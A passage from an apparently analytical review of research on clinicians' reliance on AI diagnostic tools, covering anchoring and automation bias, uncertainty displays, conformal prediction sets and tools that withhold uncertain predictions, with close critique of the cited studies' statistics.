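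This evidence is weak. The eight combinations of order and output had about 19 physicians each on average, so a difference of 19 percentage points amounts to about four people. The definition of deference is also loose. Working alone, the physicians put the right diagnosis first in only 11.5% of cases, and each saw only two or three cases where the AI was wrong. If the cases were equally hard, a physician who never looked at the AI output would misdiagnose both of two such cases 78% of the time (0.885 × 0.885), and could still be counted as deferential.

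The low starting accuracy also weakens Xu and colleagues' reassuring finding that wrong advice had almost no effect on physicians' accuracy. They describe the physicians as resilient, and in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu explains that a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind" and checks the AI's explanation against it. In this task the physicians' own diagnoses were usually wrong, so wrong advice could do little further harm. A better test would use cases that physicians mostly get right on their own, as the general practitioners did with everyday lesions.

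*AI Consilium* also describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI advice improved diagnosis as either a first or a second opinion. Asking clinicians to decide first is a sensible precaution against anchoring, but nobody has shown that it produces better final decisions. It would also be hard to apply to a tool like eCARTv5, which keeps updating its score.

### When outcomes contradict the advice

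In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two online experiments to test whether clinicians discover a tool's errors by seeing what happens to their patients. Physicians treated 60 fictitious patients, one at a time, for an invented disease. An AI system had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug, then learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups.

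In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the second, with 118 other physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered whether or not they took it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues took the difference between the two recovery rates as the correct answer.

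| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled low sensitivity | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug that works: patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Drug that works: mean rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Worthless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Worthless drug: mean rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The labels influenced what physicians did and what they believed afterwards. In the first experiment, many patients with the less favourable label went without a drug that would have helped them. Physicians who thought the AI was reliable, or who had a more positive attitude to AI in general, did not follow the labels significantly more than others.

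Physicians rated the drug that worked and the drug that did nothing almost the same, which suggests a second error besides trusting the labels. In both experiments 70% of treated patients recovered, and the physicians' ratings for the "highly sensitive" group were close to 70. They may have judged the drug mainly by how many treated patients recovered, without considering how many would have recovered anyway.

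The physicians' own choices made that comparison harder. In the second experiment, the average physician left only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated. But they also left about 19 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients untreated. That was enough to show that the drug made no difference, yet they still rated it at 47. A lack of evidence therefore explains only part of the failure.

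The disease and the drug were fictitious, so these physicians had no medical knowledge to draw on. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the label may have been reasonable at first, and they urge caution in applying the results to real practice. But the task was easier than practice in one respect, because every decision brought an immediate and unambiguous result. If a ward team responds to a flag and the patient stays stable, nobody can tell whether the team prevented a deterioration or the flag was a false alarm. Hospitals should probably not rely on staff to notice from experience that a tool is performing badly.

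### Why clinicians defer

One explanation is anchoring, in which the first number or diagnosis a person sees pulls their final judgement towards it. For numerical estimates, researchers can measure this as the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice, as a fraction of the distance between the two. For example, if a nurse first estimates a patient's risk at 30%, sees a tool's estimate of 16% and settles on 23%, the nurse has moved half the distance, so the weight is 0.5.

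Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, cite a study of cancer risk assessment in which general practitioners gave AI advice an average weight of about 0.54. They note that a weight of 0.5 is generally sensible if the advice is independent and well intentioned. Moving towards the tool's estimate can therefore be reasonable, but it becomes a bias when clinicians move just as far towards a poor estimate as towards a good one.

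In one experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then did so again at least two weeks later with an AI prediction beside each image. The AI prediction influenced the final estimate nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate did. In about 7% of the AI-assisted estimates, the expert saw a wrong prediction and changed from a right answer to a wrong one, judged by which side of a 25% threshold the estimate fell on. Some of these changes might have occurred without AI, since experts' estimates vary from one occasion to the next.

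That 7% can't be compared directly with the third of right answers that physicians gave up in Chanda and colleagues' study, because the denominators differ. Rosbach and colleagues divided by all decisions, including those where the AI was right. By that method, Chanda and colleagues' figure would be 17 of 736, or 2.3%. A rate calculated this way will always be low for a tool that is seldom wrong, even if clinicians follow the tool uncritically.

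Advice can also make doctors less likely to search for other evidence. Gaube and colleagues suggest that a proposed diagnosis leads doctors to look for features that fit it. In an experiment with 2,784 participants described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions if the correction required extra work. Their task was annotation, not medicine, but a tired doctor with a full ward has similar reasons to accept a suggestion without checking it.

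When a tool raises no flag, a clinician may not search at all. Researchers call the result an omission error, whereas acting on a wrong suggestion is a commission error. Nearly all the experiments above concern wrong suggestions, but the ward patient at 16% is at risk of an omission error because the tool raises no flag for them. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an older imaging finding that is closer to this case, in which incorrect prompts from detection software led readers to miss cancers they had identified without it.

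Workload is a third explanation. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which treats automation bias as a problem of how people divide their attention. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, pathologists made half of their estimates under a time limit. The time limit did not make wrong reversals more frequent, but the experts gave the AI more weight and their errors in those cases were larger. Reading a caveat also takes attention, so caveats may have the least effect when staff are busiest.

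Clinicians may also assume that the tool has been validated. Vinas and colleagues did not tell their physicians whether anyone had tested the AI system, and they think that most assumed it had been validated. Doctors have good reason to trust approved protocols, which usually rest on more evidence than one doctor can collect. Labeling a tool as experimental might make clinicians less likely to assume it has been validated, but Vinas and colleagues did not try this.

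### Good advice ignored

Clinicians also reject advice that would have helped them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Half of the physicians had access to a language model. The median diagnostic reasoning score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

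In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians gave up a right answer for a wrong one from CORA 17 times and failed to adopt a right answer from CORA 61 times. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so physicians would have scored higher than their actual 82.6% if they had always followed it. Even when they saw no support in the citations, CORA was right in 50 of the 75 disagreements in which either it or the physician was right. In those disagreements, physicians kept 23 right answers and 33 wrong ones.

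Blind trust is still a poor policy for patient care. The experiment used examination questions that suited CORA, since Chanda and colleagues had included only those for which it found enough relevant text, and a patient's doctor also has information that the software lacks. But when a tool makes fewer errors, a general increase in caution leads clinicians to reject more good advice for each error they catch. CORA used a fairly modest model here, Llama-4 Scout. With GPT-5 it answered 93.0% of the benchmark questions correctly.

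## Does showing a model's uncertainty change clinical decisions?

A model's uncertainty varies from patient to patient, so showing it could be more useful than a general warning if the uncertainty is usually high when the prediction is wrong.

To test whether showing uncertainty changes decisions, researchers need to randomly assign clinicians to see the same predictions with or without it. Several studies instead show the uncertainty to every clinician and compare how they respond to confident and unconfident predictions. That comparison can mislead because cases with uncertain predictions are often hard for doctors too. For example, a doctor may hesitate over a blurred X-ray regardless of the confidence score shown with it.

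Little research exists on whether showing a model's uncertainty changes clinical decisions. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found only two studies that told participants how certain the AI was. In one, the information improved diagnostic performance overall, but performance fell when the AI conveyed high certainty. In the other, explanations of low-certainty recommendations helped experts but not non-experts.

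### Confident outputs compared with unconfident ones

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 US clinicians, mostly radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. They worked through rounds of ten images, always in the same order. They did the first round without the software. In the second, the software suggested a diagnosis, and in the third it added a percentage for each of the three diagnoses. The last two rounds also marked the tumour's suspected location, first plainly and then with areas of high and low confidence. The software's overall accuracy was 81%.

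The analysis sorted suggestions by their highest percentage and compared them with the suggestions that came without one:

| Change from suggestions without a percentage | Low confidence (under 90%) | High confidence (90% or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (five-point scale) | −0.16 (p = 0.023) | +0.10 (p = 0.169) |
| Agreement (five-point scale) | −0.19 (p = 0.005) | +0.11 (p = 0.121) |
| Correct diagnoses (percentage points) | −8.7 (p = 0.675) | −1.5 (p = 0.020) |

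Clinicians trusted low-confidence suggestions less, agreed with them less and took longer over them. Rezaeian and colleagues write in their abstract that high confidence "substantially increased trust", but the increase was small and could easily be due to chance.

They also conclude that high confidence led to overreliance and so to worse diagnoses. This conclusion depends on the last row of the table, which almost certainly contains an error. The row reports a significant drop of 1.5 points with high confidence, and a drop of 8.7 points with low confidence that is nowhere near significant. For both results to be correct, the low-confidence estimate would have to be about 32 times less precise than the high-confidence one, but for trust and agreement the two estimates are about equally precise. Swapping the two p-values would make them equally precise here too, and the significant drop would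 then be the one with low confidence. Swapping the two drops would also make them equally precise, but high confidence would then have a significant drop of 8.7 points. The published figures don't show which correction is right, so this study is poor evidence that high confidence scores harm accuracy.

A corrected table would still not isolate the effect of the scores. Low and high scores appeared on different images, and the low-scoring images were probably harder. Clinicians saw all the suggestions without percentages earlier, when they had less practice with the software. When a clinician agreed with the software, the researchers counted its diagnosis as the clinician's own, so any difference in accuracy partly reflects how often the software was right.

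A larger study of melanoma shows how much the apparent benefit of a display can depend on what it is compared with. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, asked 116 clinicians to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles in magnified photographs. (Some of the same researchers later ran the CORA experiment.) The clinicians first worked alone, then with the software's diagnoses, and finally with its diagnoses, explanations and an indication of its certainty. Their balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 66.2% alone to 72.3% with the diagnoses. Adding the explanations and certainty brought it to 73.2%, which was not a clear improvement over the diagnoses alone.

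In the final phase, the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses averaged 7.82 when the software was confident and 7.69 when it was uncertain. This difference was statistically significant (p = 0.039). But a similar gap had existed in the second phase, when nobody could see how certain the software was:

| Average rating | Software confident | Software uncertain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
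| Own confidence, certainty hidden | 7.54 | 7.47 | 0.07 |
| Own confidence, certainty shown | 7.82 | 7.69 | 0.13 |
| Trust in the software, certainty hidden | 6.74 | 6.67 | 0.07 |
| Trust in the software, certainty shown | 6.95 | 6.96 | −0.01 |

The best estimate is that the display raised clinicians' confidence by 0.06 points (0.13 minus 0.07), but the explanations were introduced at the same time and may account for that increase. The significance test treated the 1,714 readings as independent, although each clinician contributed about 15, which can make a small difference seem more certain than it is. Trust did not depend on the software's certainty in either phase.

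There is also no sign that the additional information protected the clinicians from errors. When the software was wrong, they agreed with it 63% of the time before they saw explanations and certainty and 67.9% of the time afterwards, a rise that may be due to chance.

In the third study, *Development of an artificial intelligence bacteremia prediction model* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2023), 20 emergency physicians each reviewed 100 past cases of patients who had had blood cultures. For each case, the physician estimated the probability of bacteraemia (bacteria in the blood), saw the model's estimate with a 95% interval, and then gave a new estimate. The researchers called the model uncertain if its interval included 5%, the risk threshold they had chosen in advance. They also grouped the cases by the physician's initial confidence.

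The table gives the probability of ranking a patient with bacteraemia above a patient without it, where 0.5 is chance.

| Cases | Model | Physicians before | Physicians after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 0.770 | 0.639 | 0.703 |
| Model certain (585) | 0.794 | 0.649 | 0.710 |
| Model uncertain (415) | 0.616 | 0.567 | 0.593 |
| Physician confident (213) | 0.772 | 0.720 | 0.762 |
| Physician unsure (787) | 0.770 | 0.610 | 0.694 |

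The physicians' sensitivity at the 5% threshold rose from 83.9% to 90.4%, and their specificity did not change. Physicians who had been unsure improved twice as much as those who had been confident (0.084 versus 0.042), though they had more room to improve. Choi and colleagues conclude that the model helped most when the physician was unsure and the model was certain.

The figures give little evidence that the physicians used the intervals to decide when to follow the model. They closed 42% of the gap between their own ranking and the model's when the model was certain, and 53% when it was uncertain, although the gain in the uncertain cases was smaller in absolute terms and could be due to chance. The physicians seem to have gained less from uncertain predictions because those predictions were worse, not because they discounted them. The uncertain cases were also bound to be hard to rank,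 since an interval that includes 5% usually belongs to a patient whose risk is near 5%, and patients with similar risks are difficult to put in order.

Every physician in this study saw the intervals, so the study doesn't show what they would have done with the estimates alone. When asked afterwards whether the intervals had made the model more trustworthy, they gave an average rating of 4.1 out of 5, the same as for the model's explanations.

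### Experiments that varied the display

Showing physicians a reliability signal improved their diagnostic reasoning in a randomised trial. The preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports that 72 physicians with training in AI worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three cases. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. Blinded reviewers scored diagnostic reasoning 7.6 percentage points higher in the group that saw the reliability signals.

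The researchers averaged the judgements of three language models from different families to produce the ratings, rather than using ChatGPT's own estimate of its uncertainty. This is closer to a second opinion and may expose errors that a model's own confidence score would miss. The physicians received the benchmark figure and the case ratings together, so the trial cannot show which of them helped.

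Half of the recommendations were deliberately wrong, so there were far more errors to flag than there would be with a tool that is seldom wrong. The trial is good evidence that case-specific signals can help physicians, but the size of the benefit would probably differ in ordinary use.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, ran a larger randomised experiment, though not with a sample of clinicians. Their 192 participants answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of a language model that was right on four and wrong on four. One group saw the model's answers with no uncertainty information. A second saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a third saw a score for each step of the argument, and a fourth saw the doubtful words shaded in red. All participants could check facts on the web.

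Shading words made people agree with the model more often, whereas a warning should reduce agreement when half the answers are wrong. Scores for the whole answer or for each step did not increase agreement, but they lowered people's confidence in their own answers. People who saw scores for each step also checked the web less, perhaps because they felt the display had already shown them where the problems were. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. Villavicencio and colleagues think this may be because the questions were so hard.

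A clinician would know more about the subject and might use the signals better. Still, the experiment shows that an uncertainty display can replace checking instead of prompting it, a risk that a study of trust or confidence alone would miss.

### Lists of possible diagnoses

Conformal prediction can express uncertainty by giving clinicians a list of diagnoses instead of one. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) gives an example in which the software returns the set of diseases {B, D} at a 95% confidence level. A longer list means the software is less certain, but asking for a higher confidence level also makes the lists longer.

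Developers often build such a list from an ordinary model, for example one that gives each breathless patient a probability for several diagnoses. They run the model on 999 past patients with known diagnoses and record the probability it gave to each patient's true diagnosis. Suppose that probability was at least 8% for 95% of these patients. For a new patient, the software then lists every diagnosis with a probability of 8% or more. If the model gives 55% to pneumonia, 30% to heart failure, 10% to a clot in the lung and 5% to asthma, the list contains the first three.

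If future patients resemble the 999, about 95% of the lists will contain the right diagnosis. This figure is an average over patients, which readers easily forget. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* itself explains {B, D} as meaning that the disease is B or D with 95% probability. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 patients are straightforward and their lists are right 98% of the time, while the lists for the other 100 are right 68% of the time. The average is still 95%, but a doctor with a complicated patient would be wrong to rely on it. The blog post *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (2024) criticises enthusiasts in medicine for writing as if the method could guarantee coverage for each individual, which no method can do without further assumptions.

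The number of past patients used for calibration matters too. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that the usual guarantee holds for a calibration set of any size, which may encourage clinicians to use a very small one. The guarantee averages over all the calibration sets a hospital might have drawn, but each hospital has only one. With 19 past patients, the software would set its cutoff at the lowest probability that any of them had for the true diagnosis. The chance that fewer than 90% of future lists contain the right diagnosis would then be about 1 in 7 (0.9 multiplied by itself 19 times is 0.135). With 999 patients, this chance is negligible.

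A clear advantage of lists is that they can include the right diagnosis even when the model's first choice is wrong. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) tested this on cancer data without involving clinicians. For 79.7% of the samples that the models misclassified, the list still contained the right label. In one example, the model's first choice for a breast cancer was "indeterminate", which would lead doctors to order further tests and delay treatment. The list also included triple-negative cancer, an aggressive type for which delay is dangerous, so a doctor could pursue both possibilities at once.

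Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation*, tested 62 cardiologists reading electrocardiograms. One group received a single suggested interpretation and the other a set of possible ones. The group with sets was more accurate, especially on complex cases and among cardiologists with less than ten years of experience. The effect sizes were 0.53 and 0.67 standard deviations. An effect of 0.53 means that the average cardiologist with sets did better than about 70% of those with single suggestions. This was a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which researchers simulate the software, so the result does not establish that a working system would produce equally helpful sets.

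The comparison also gives the sets an advantage unrelated to uncertainty. A list of three interpretations is more likely to include the right one than a single suggestion is, and a cardiologist may recognise it there. To test whether the varying length of the list matters, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, compared conformal sets with fixed-length lists that contained the right answer equally often. Conformal sets led to higher accuracy in their preregistered randomised trial, but the participants were not clinicians. A similar trial with doctors would be valuable.

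*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that theory does not determine how a person should best use a prediction set. The best choice depends on how probable each diagnosis is, and even a correct set lists only the diagnoses. A patient with chest pain might have the list "muscle strain, heart attack" whether the chance of a heart attack is 9% or 60%. Doctors would investigate in both cases, but they would not start the same treatment. They are supposed to estimate the probabilities from their own knowledge, but the studies of diagnostic tests showed that their ability to do this is limited.

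### Which outcomes have moved

Accuracy improved in the trial with traffic lights, where physicians also received the judgement of other models, and in the experiment with cardiologists, who also received additional candidate diagnoses. When a display only added the model's uncertainty to the same answer, as in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, accuracy did not reliably improve. The melanoma study is consistent with this pattern, but it changed several things at once and did not randomise them.

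Self-reported confidence fell when Villavicencio and colleagues showed participants scores, but it rose in the final phase of the melanoma study, where clinicians also saw explanations. How certain the software was seems to have made hardly any difference to that rise. Trust fell with low scores in the breast cancer study but not with uncertain outputs in the melanoma study. A fall in trust is desirable only when the prediction is wrong, so an average trust score is not enough to judge whether a display has worked.

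Evidence on reliance is more limited. Most of these experiments measured agreement, which does not distinguish between the two reliance rates described in the previous section. All of the clinicians worked on images or written cases, so these experiments provide no evidence about patient outcomes.

### Why a display may fail

A model can report high confidence in a wrong answer. In the cancer tests above, about a fifth of the misclassified samples had lists that left out the right label, so a doctor who considered only the listed diagnoses would have missed it. Some errors are especially hard for a model to detect. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues mention that skin cancer models can learn from rulers or surgical ink marks in photographs, because these appear more often beside certain diagnoses. Such a model could call a harmless mole with an ink mark a melanoma and report high confidence, because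 the photograph resembles the melanoma photographs it was trained on. Showing that confidence to a doctor would make the error more believable.

A second problem is that the signal may not vary enough to change what a clinician should do. Suppose a doctor working alone is right 65% of the time, and a tool is right 85% of the time when it is confident and 70% when it is not. The tool's confidence is informative, but the doctor's best policy is to follow the tool in both cases. A doctor who overrules the unconfident outputs lowers their accuracy from 70% to 65%. If the tool were right only 50% of the time when unconfident, overruling it would raise accuracy by 15 points. The signal is most useful when it separates cases in which the tool is better than the doctor from cases in which the doctor is better. (Doctors who know which of their own judgements to trust could do better than either fixed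 policy.)

The bacteraemia study suggests that real signals may fail this test. When the model was uncertain, it still ranked patients slightly better than the unaided physicians (0.616 against 0.567). These estimates are imprecise, and the physicians may have been better on some of the cases. But ignoring the model whenever its interval included the threshold would have meant ignoring it in 415 of the 1,000 cases, and there is no sign that this would have helped.

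Showing uncertainty may also make people less confident without improving their choices. The best example comes from outside patient care. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested software that forecasts how many nurses a ward will need and how many will be absent. Twelve ward managers or their assistants and four nurses used the forecasts without uncertainty and with a shaded 95% interval, in random order. They then used a third version that also showed how past forecasts had compared with what happened.

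Participants' confidence in their decisions averaged 5.00 out of 7 without intervals and 3.94 with them. With past performance added, it averaged 4.44, which was not clearly different from either. Participants were about equally good at identifying the days on which they needed to change the schedule. They scored 0.96 without intervals and 0.94 with them, where 1 means finding all of the right days and no wrong ones.

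The score for this choice was already 0.96 at the start, so the intervals could hardly improve it. They might have helped with a harder choice, such as whether to call in another nurse when the forecast was close to the staffing limit. The staff's loss of confidence would also be reasonable if they had been too sure of the forecasts before, but so many misread the uncertainty that it is hard to attribute the loss to a better understanding of it. When asked to pick the days with the least uncertain forecast of care needs, they scored only 0.38 on the same scale, although an information button explained that a wider band meant a less certain forecast.

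Other formats, such as frequencies, may work better. Rollwagen and colleagues cite a skin cancer screening experiment by Cao and colleagues in which showing the model's uncertainty as frequencies helped users adjust their reliance more appropriately. It also reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. This fits the older finding that health professionals reason better with counts of people than with percentages.

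### A trial that would isolate the interval

A trial planned by the University of California, San Francisco, *Transforming Clinical Decision Support Systems* (NCT07457840), would make the comparison that the bacteraemia study lacks. It would recruit 100 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from US academic institutions. In May 2026 its registry entry listed it as not yet recruiting.

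Each participant will read eight cases of chest pain or breathlessness and give a probability for each of five possible diagnoses. They will then see a simulated AI output, revise their probabilities, and choose and rank tests and treatments. The trial independently varies whether the estimate comes with a 95% interval and whether the software shows its own predicted probability or uses its evidence to update the clinician's starting probability.

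The updated display multiplies the odds from the doctor's own estimate by a likelihood ratio from the AI. Suppose a doctor gives a patient a 30% chance of a clot in the lung and the AI's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3. The starting odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43, and tripling them gives 1.29, a probability of 56%. A doctor who started at 10% would see 25%. The standard display would show both doctors the same percentage and leave them to combine it with their own judgement, which many doctors do badly. The updated display does the arithmetic for them, but if the AI's output is misleading, the error is built into the number they see.

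The trial randomly assigns displays to cases, so it can separate the effect of intervals from the difficulty of the case. It can also show whether intervals help more with one kind of estimate than with the other. Half of the outputs each participant sees will be deliberately misleading. Clinicians will give their own probabilities before seeing each output, so the researchers can measure how far it shifts them. If intervals work, clinicians would move less towards the misleading outputs than they do without intervals, and just as far towards the accurate ones. If they moved less towards both, the intervals would be acting as a general warning.

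With 100 participants, it will be hard to detect whether intervals affect clinicians differently when the model's output is misleading than when it is accurate. UCSF calculated that the trial has an 86% chance of detecting the expected overall effect of intervals on diagnostic accuracy. If intervals had an effect of that size on misleading outputs and none on accurate ones, the overall effect would be half as large. The chance of detecting it would fall to about one in three, as would the chance of detecting a difference between the two kinds of output. A null result would therefore not rule out that intervals protect clinicians from errors. Participants will also see every type of display within eight cases, so an interval on one case may affect how they treat the next estimate shown without one.

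The result will also depend on how wide the researchers make the intervals around the misleading outputs, which the registry entry does not specify. If these intervals are as wide as those around accurate outputs, clinicians will be unable to tell the two kinds of output apart, and the intervals can only make clinicians more or less cautious in general. If the intervals around misleading outputs are always wider, the trial will test a signal that detects errors better than a real model's uncertainty is likely to.

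## What happens when the tool withholds an uncertain prediction?

If clinicians do not reliably discount uncertain predictions, a tool could instead withhold them (selective prediction) and tell the clinician it has done so. Clinicians cannot follow a wrong prediction they never see, but knowing that the tool assessed the patient and gave no answer may affect what they decide.

Simulations of selective prediction usually ignore the possibility that withholding a prediction changes the clinician's decision. Researchers take past cases with both a software prediction and a decision by a clinician who worked without the software. They count the software's prediction where it would have been confident and the clinician's decision everywhere else. Suppose the software handles 800 of 1,000 scans and gets 95% of them right, and radiologists working without it got 80% of the other 200 right. The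 simulated accuracy is 92%. But if the message "the model defers to you" lowered the radiologists' accuracy on those 200 scans to 70%, the actual overall accuracy would be 90%.

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tested its deferral system CoDoC only on historical data. It reports 25% fewer false positives on a mammography dataset and, in "hypothetical simulations", two thirds fewer cases for clinicians to read. Results like these show what a system could achieve if clinicians kept working as they did before they had it.

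In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) studied withheld predictions outside medicine. They asked 198 online participants whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. The software had deferred on every photograph, but participants were told so for only half of them. Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message, and 61.9% of the time when they were told that the software had deferred but were not shown its prediction. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the message made people concentrate harder. Showing the prediction lowered accuracy, mainly because people followed it when it was wrong.

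The deferral message helped in this task, but each photograph involved only one question. A clinical tool may predict several conditions at once and withhold one prediction while showing the others.

### An experiment with partial silence

A preregistered experiment tested this with 259 clinicians in nine US states. Most were senior physicians at university hospitals, and about a quarter were nurse practitioners or physician assistants. Each read nine written cases drawn from real patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot keep oxygen or carbon dioxide at safe levels. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting obstruction of the airways), and a patient could have any combination of them or none. The clinicians judged how likely each cause was and chose treatments.

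The clinicians worked on the first three cases without AI. In the other six, a model scored each cause from 0 to 100, and a score of 50 or more meant that it predicted the cause was present. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. For the other 134, the tool withheld a set of scores, most of which were wrong, and displayed a message that it was deferring to the clinician. Three of the six cases contained at least one score from this set. Across the study's 45 cases, the set included 28 of the 135 predictions. The model was right on only 10% of those, on average, and on 91% of the rest.

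The table shows results for the conditions the model mostly got wrong. The false-positive rate is the share of patients without a condition whom clinicians diagnosed or treated for it, and the false-negative rate is the share of patients with the condition whom they did not diagnose or treat.

| | Without AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment: accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
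| Treatment: false-positive rate | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Treatment: false-negative rate | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Diagnosis: accuracy | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Diagnosis: false-positive rate | 28% | 44% | 21% |
| Diagnosis: false-negative rate | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Wrong predictions lowered treatment accuracy by 12 percentage points, and withholding them recovered 5 of the 12. The remaining gap of 7 points could be due to chance. Withholding also returned unnecessary treatment to its original level, but missed treatment stayed well above it, at 42% compared with 31%. That difference was statistically significant, while the rise in missed diagnoses from 39% to 46% was not. In their abstract the researchers describe these changes as increases of 35% and 18%, which are relative to the starting rates. (The abstract also gives accuracies of 66%, 56% and 64%, which match neither set of figures in the appendix.)

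The false-negative rates suggest that clinicians interpreted a missing score much like a low one. For a patient with pneumonia, a wrong score is one below 50, meaning that pneumonia is unlikely. Clinicians failed to treat 41% of patients with pneumonia when they saw these mostly wrong scores and 42% when they saw no score, so a missing score was about as harmful to these patients as a wrong one.

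### Why a missing score may count against a disease

Before seeing the tool, clinicians in the withholding group had to choose the correct meaning of a deferral from three options, and they couldn't continue until they did. The correct option was that the tool "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that the clinician should make their own assessment. One of the wrong options was that the tool believed the condition was absent. But choosing the right definition from a list is easier than applying it while weighing an X-ray, blood results and two other scores. The researchers accept that some participants may not have fully understood what a deferral meant.

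They also suggest availability bias, the tendency to judge something more likely because it comes to mind easily. If the tool shows a score of 90 for heart failure and no score for pneumonia, heart failure will come to the doctor's mind more easily. The doctor may also reason that heart failure already explains the breathlessness. That is often sensible, but some of these patients had more than one cause.

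This last explanation points to a weakness in the comparison with unaided work. When the tool withheld one score, clinicians could usually still see accurate scores for other causes, whereas in the first three cases, which were unaided, they saw none. Some of the additional missed treatment may therefore be due to the displayed scores rather than the withheld one. A further group that saw the same scores without being told of a deferral would help to separate the two effects. Tiredness may also have contributed, because the unaided cases always came first. Neither problem affects the randomised comparison between showing and withholding predictions.

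Clinicians seemed to take a deferral as a sign of a hard case, but this did not prevent the missed treatments. Their average difficulty rating on a four-point scale was 1.17 without AI, 1.20 with all predictions shown and 1.27 with some withheld.

Experience with decision-support software may help clinicians when a tool withholds a prediction. Compared with unaided work, withholding raised missed treatment by 13 percentage points among the 181 clinicians who had never used such software in practice, and by 2 points among the 78 who had. The researchers did not test this difference statistically, and the experienced group was older and included more physicians. Still, the difference is a reason to try training that is longer than a single question before a hospital introduces withholding.

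### Choosing what to withhold

No deployed tool could withhold predictions as accurately as this one did. The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, so they could study clinicians' reactions separately from the quality of the selection. A deployed tool must rely on its own uncertainty, so it will withhold some correct predictions and show some wrong ones. In the wildlife study, for example, the software was right on 57.7% of all the images it deferred. If a model could identify predictions with a 10% chance of being right, reversing them would be better than hiding them.

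The experiment therefore probably overstates how much protection withholding a prediction gives in practice, and the effect of a missing score on real patients is uncertain. The clinicians completed an online survey in about 20 minutes, and no patient depended on their answers. On a ward they would feel more pressure to be right, and they could examine the patient again or order another test.

Withholding might still be worthwhile overall, because clinicians continued to benefit from the predictions they saw. On the conditions where the model was mostly right, treatment accuracy was 76% without AI, 81% when clinicians saw every prediction and 83% when the tool withheld the bad ones. Weighting each set by its share of the 135 predictions gives an overall accuracy of roughly 73% without AI, 75% with everything shown and 77% with withholding. More than half of the gain from 75% to 77% comes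 from the difference between 81% and 83%, which may be due to chance. If missing a pneumonia is much worse than giving an unnecessary antibiotic, a tool that increases missed treatment could do harm while raising accuracy.

When a tool withholds some of its advice, whether people accept the rest may depend on how expert they feel. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), participants made a series of personal finance decisions and received advice from software on either all or only some of them. The software abstained at random, and its advice was equally good in both groups. Abstention made people who considered themselves experts more likely to accept the advice they did receive, and it tended to make others less likely to. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the first effect to abstention reducing the effort of repeatedly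 reconciling advice with one's own view. Doctors may respond as the self-described experts did, but the study did not test treatment decisions.

### What clinicians say they want

Many clinicians say they would want a tool to withhold its recommendation when it has little information about patients like theirs. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 136 US clinicians with authority to prescribe, mostly from one university hospital system, about AI agents that would prescribe medicines without a clinician's approval. At most 5% supported this for new prescriptions, and 67.4% would not permit AI prescribing at all unless the agent stopped and passed a case to a clinician when its confidence was low.

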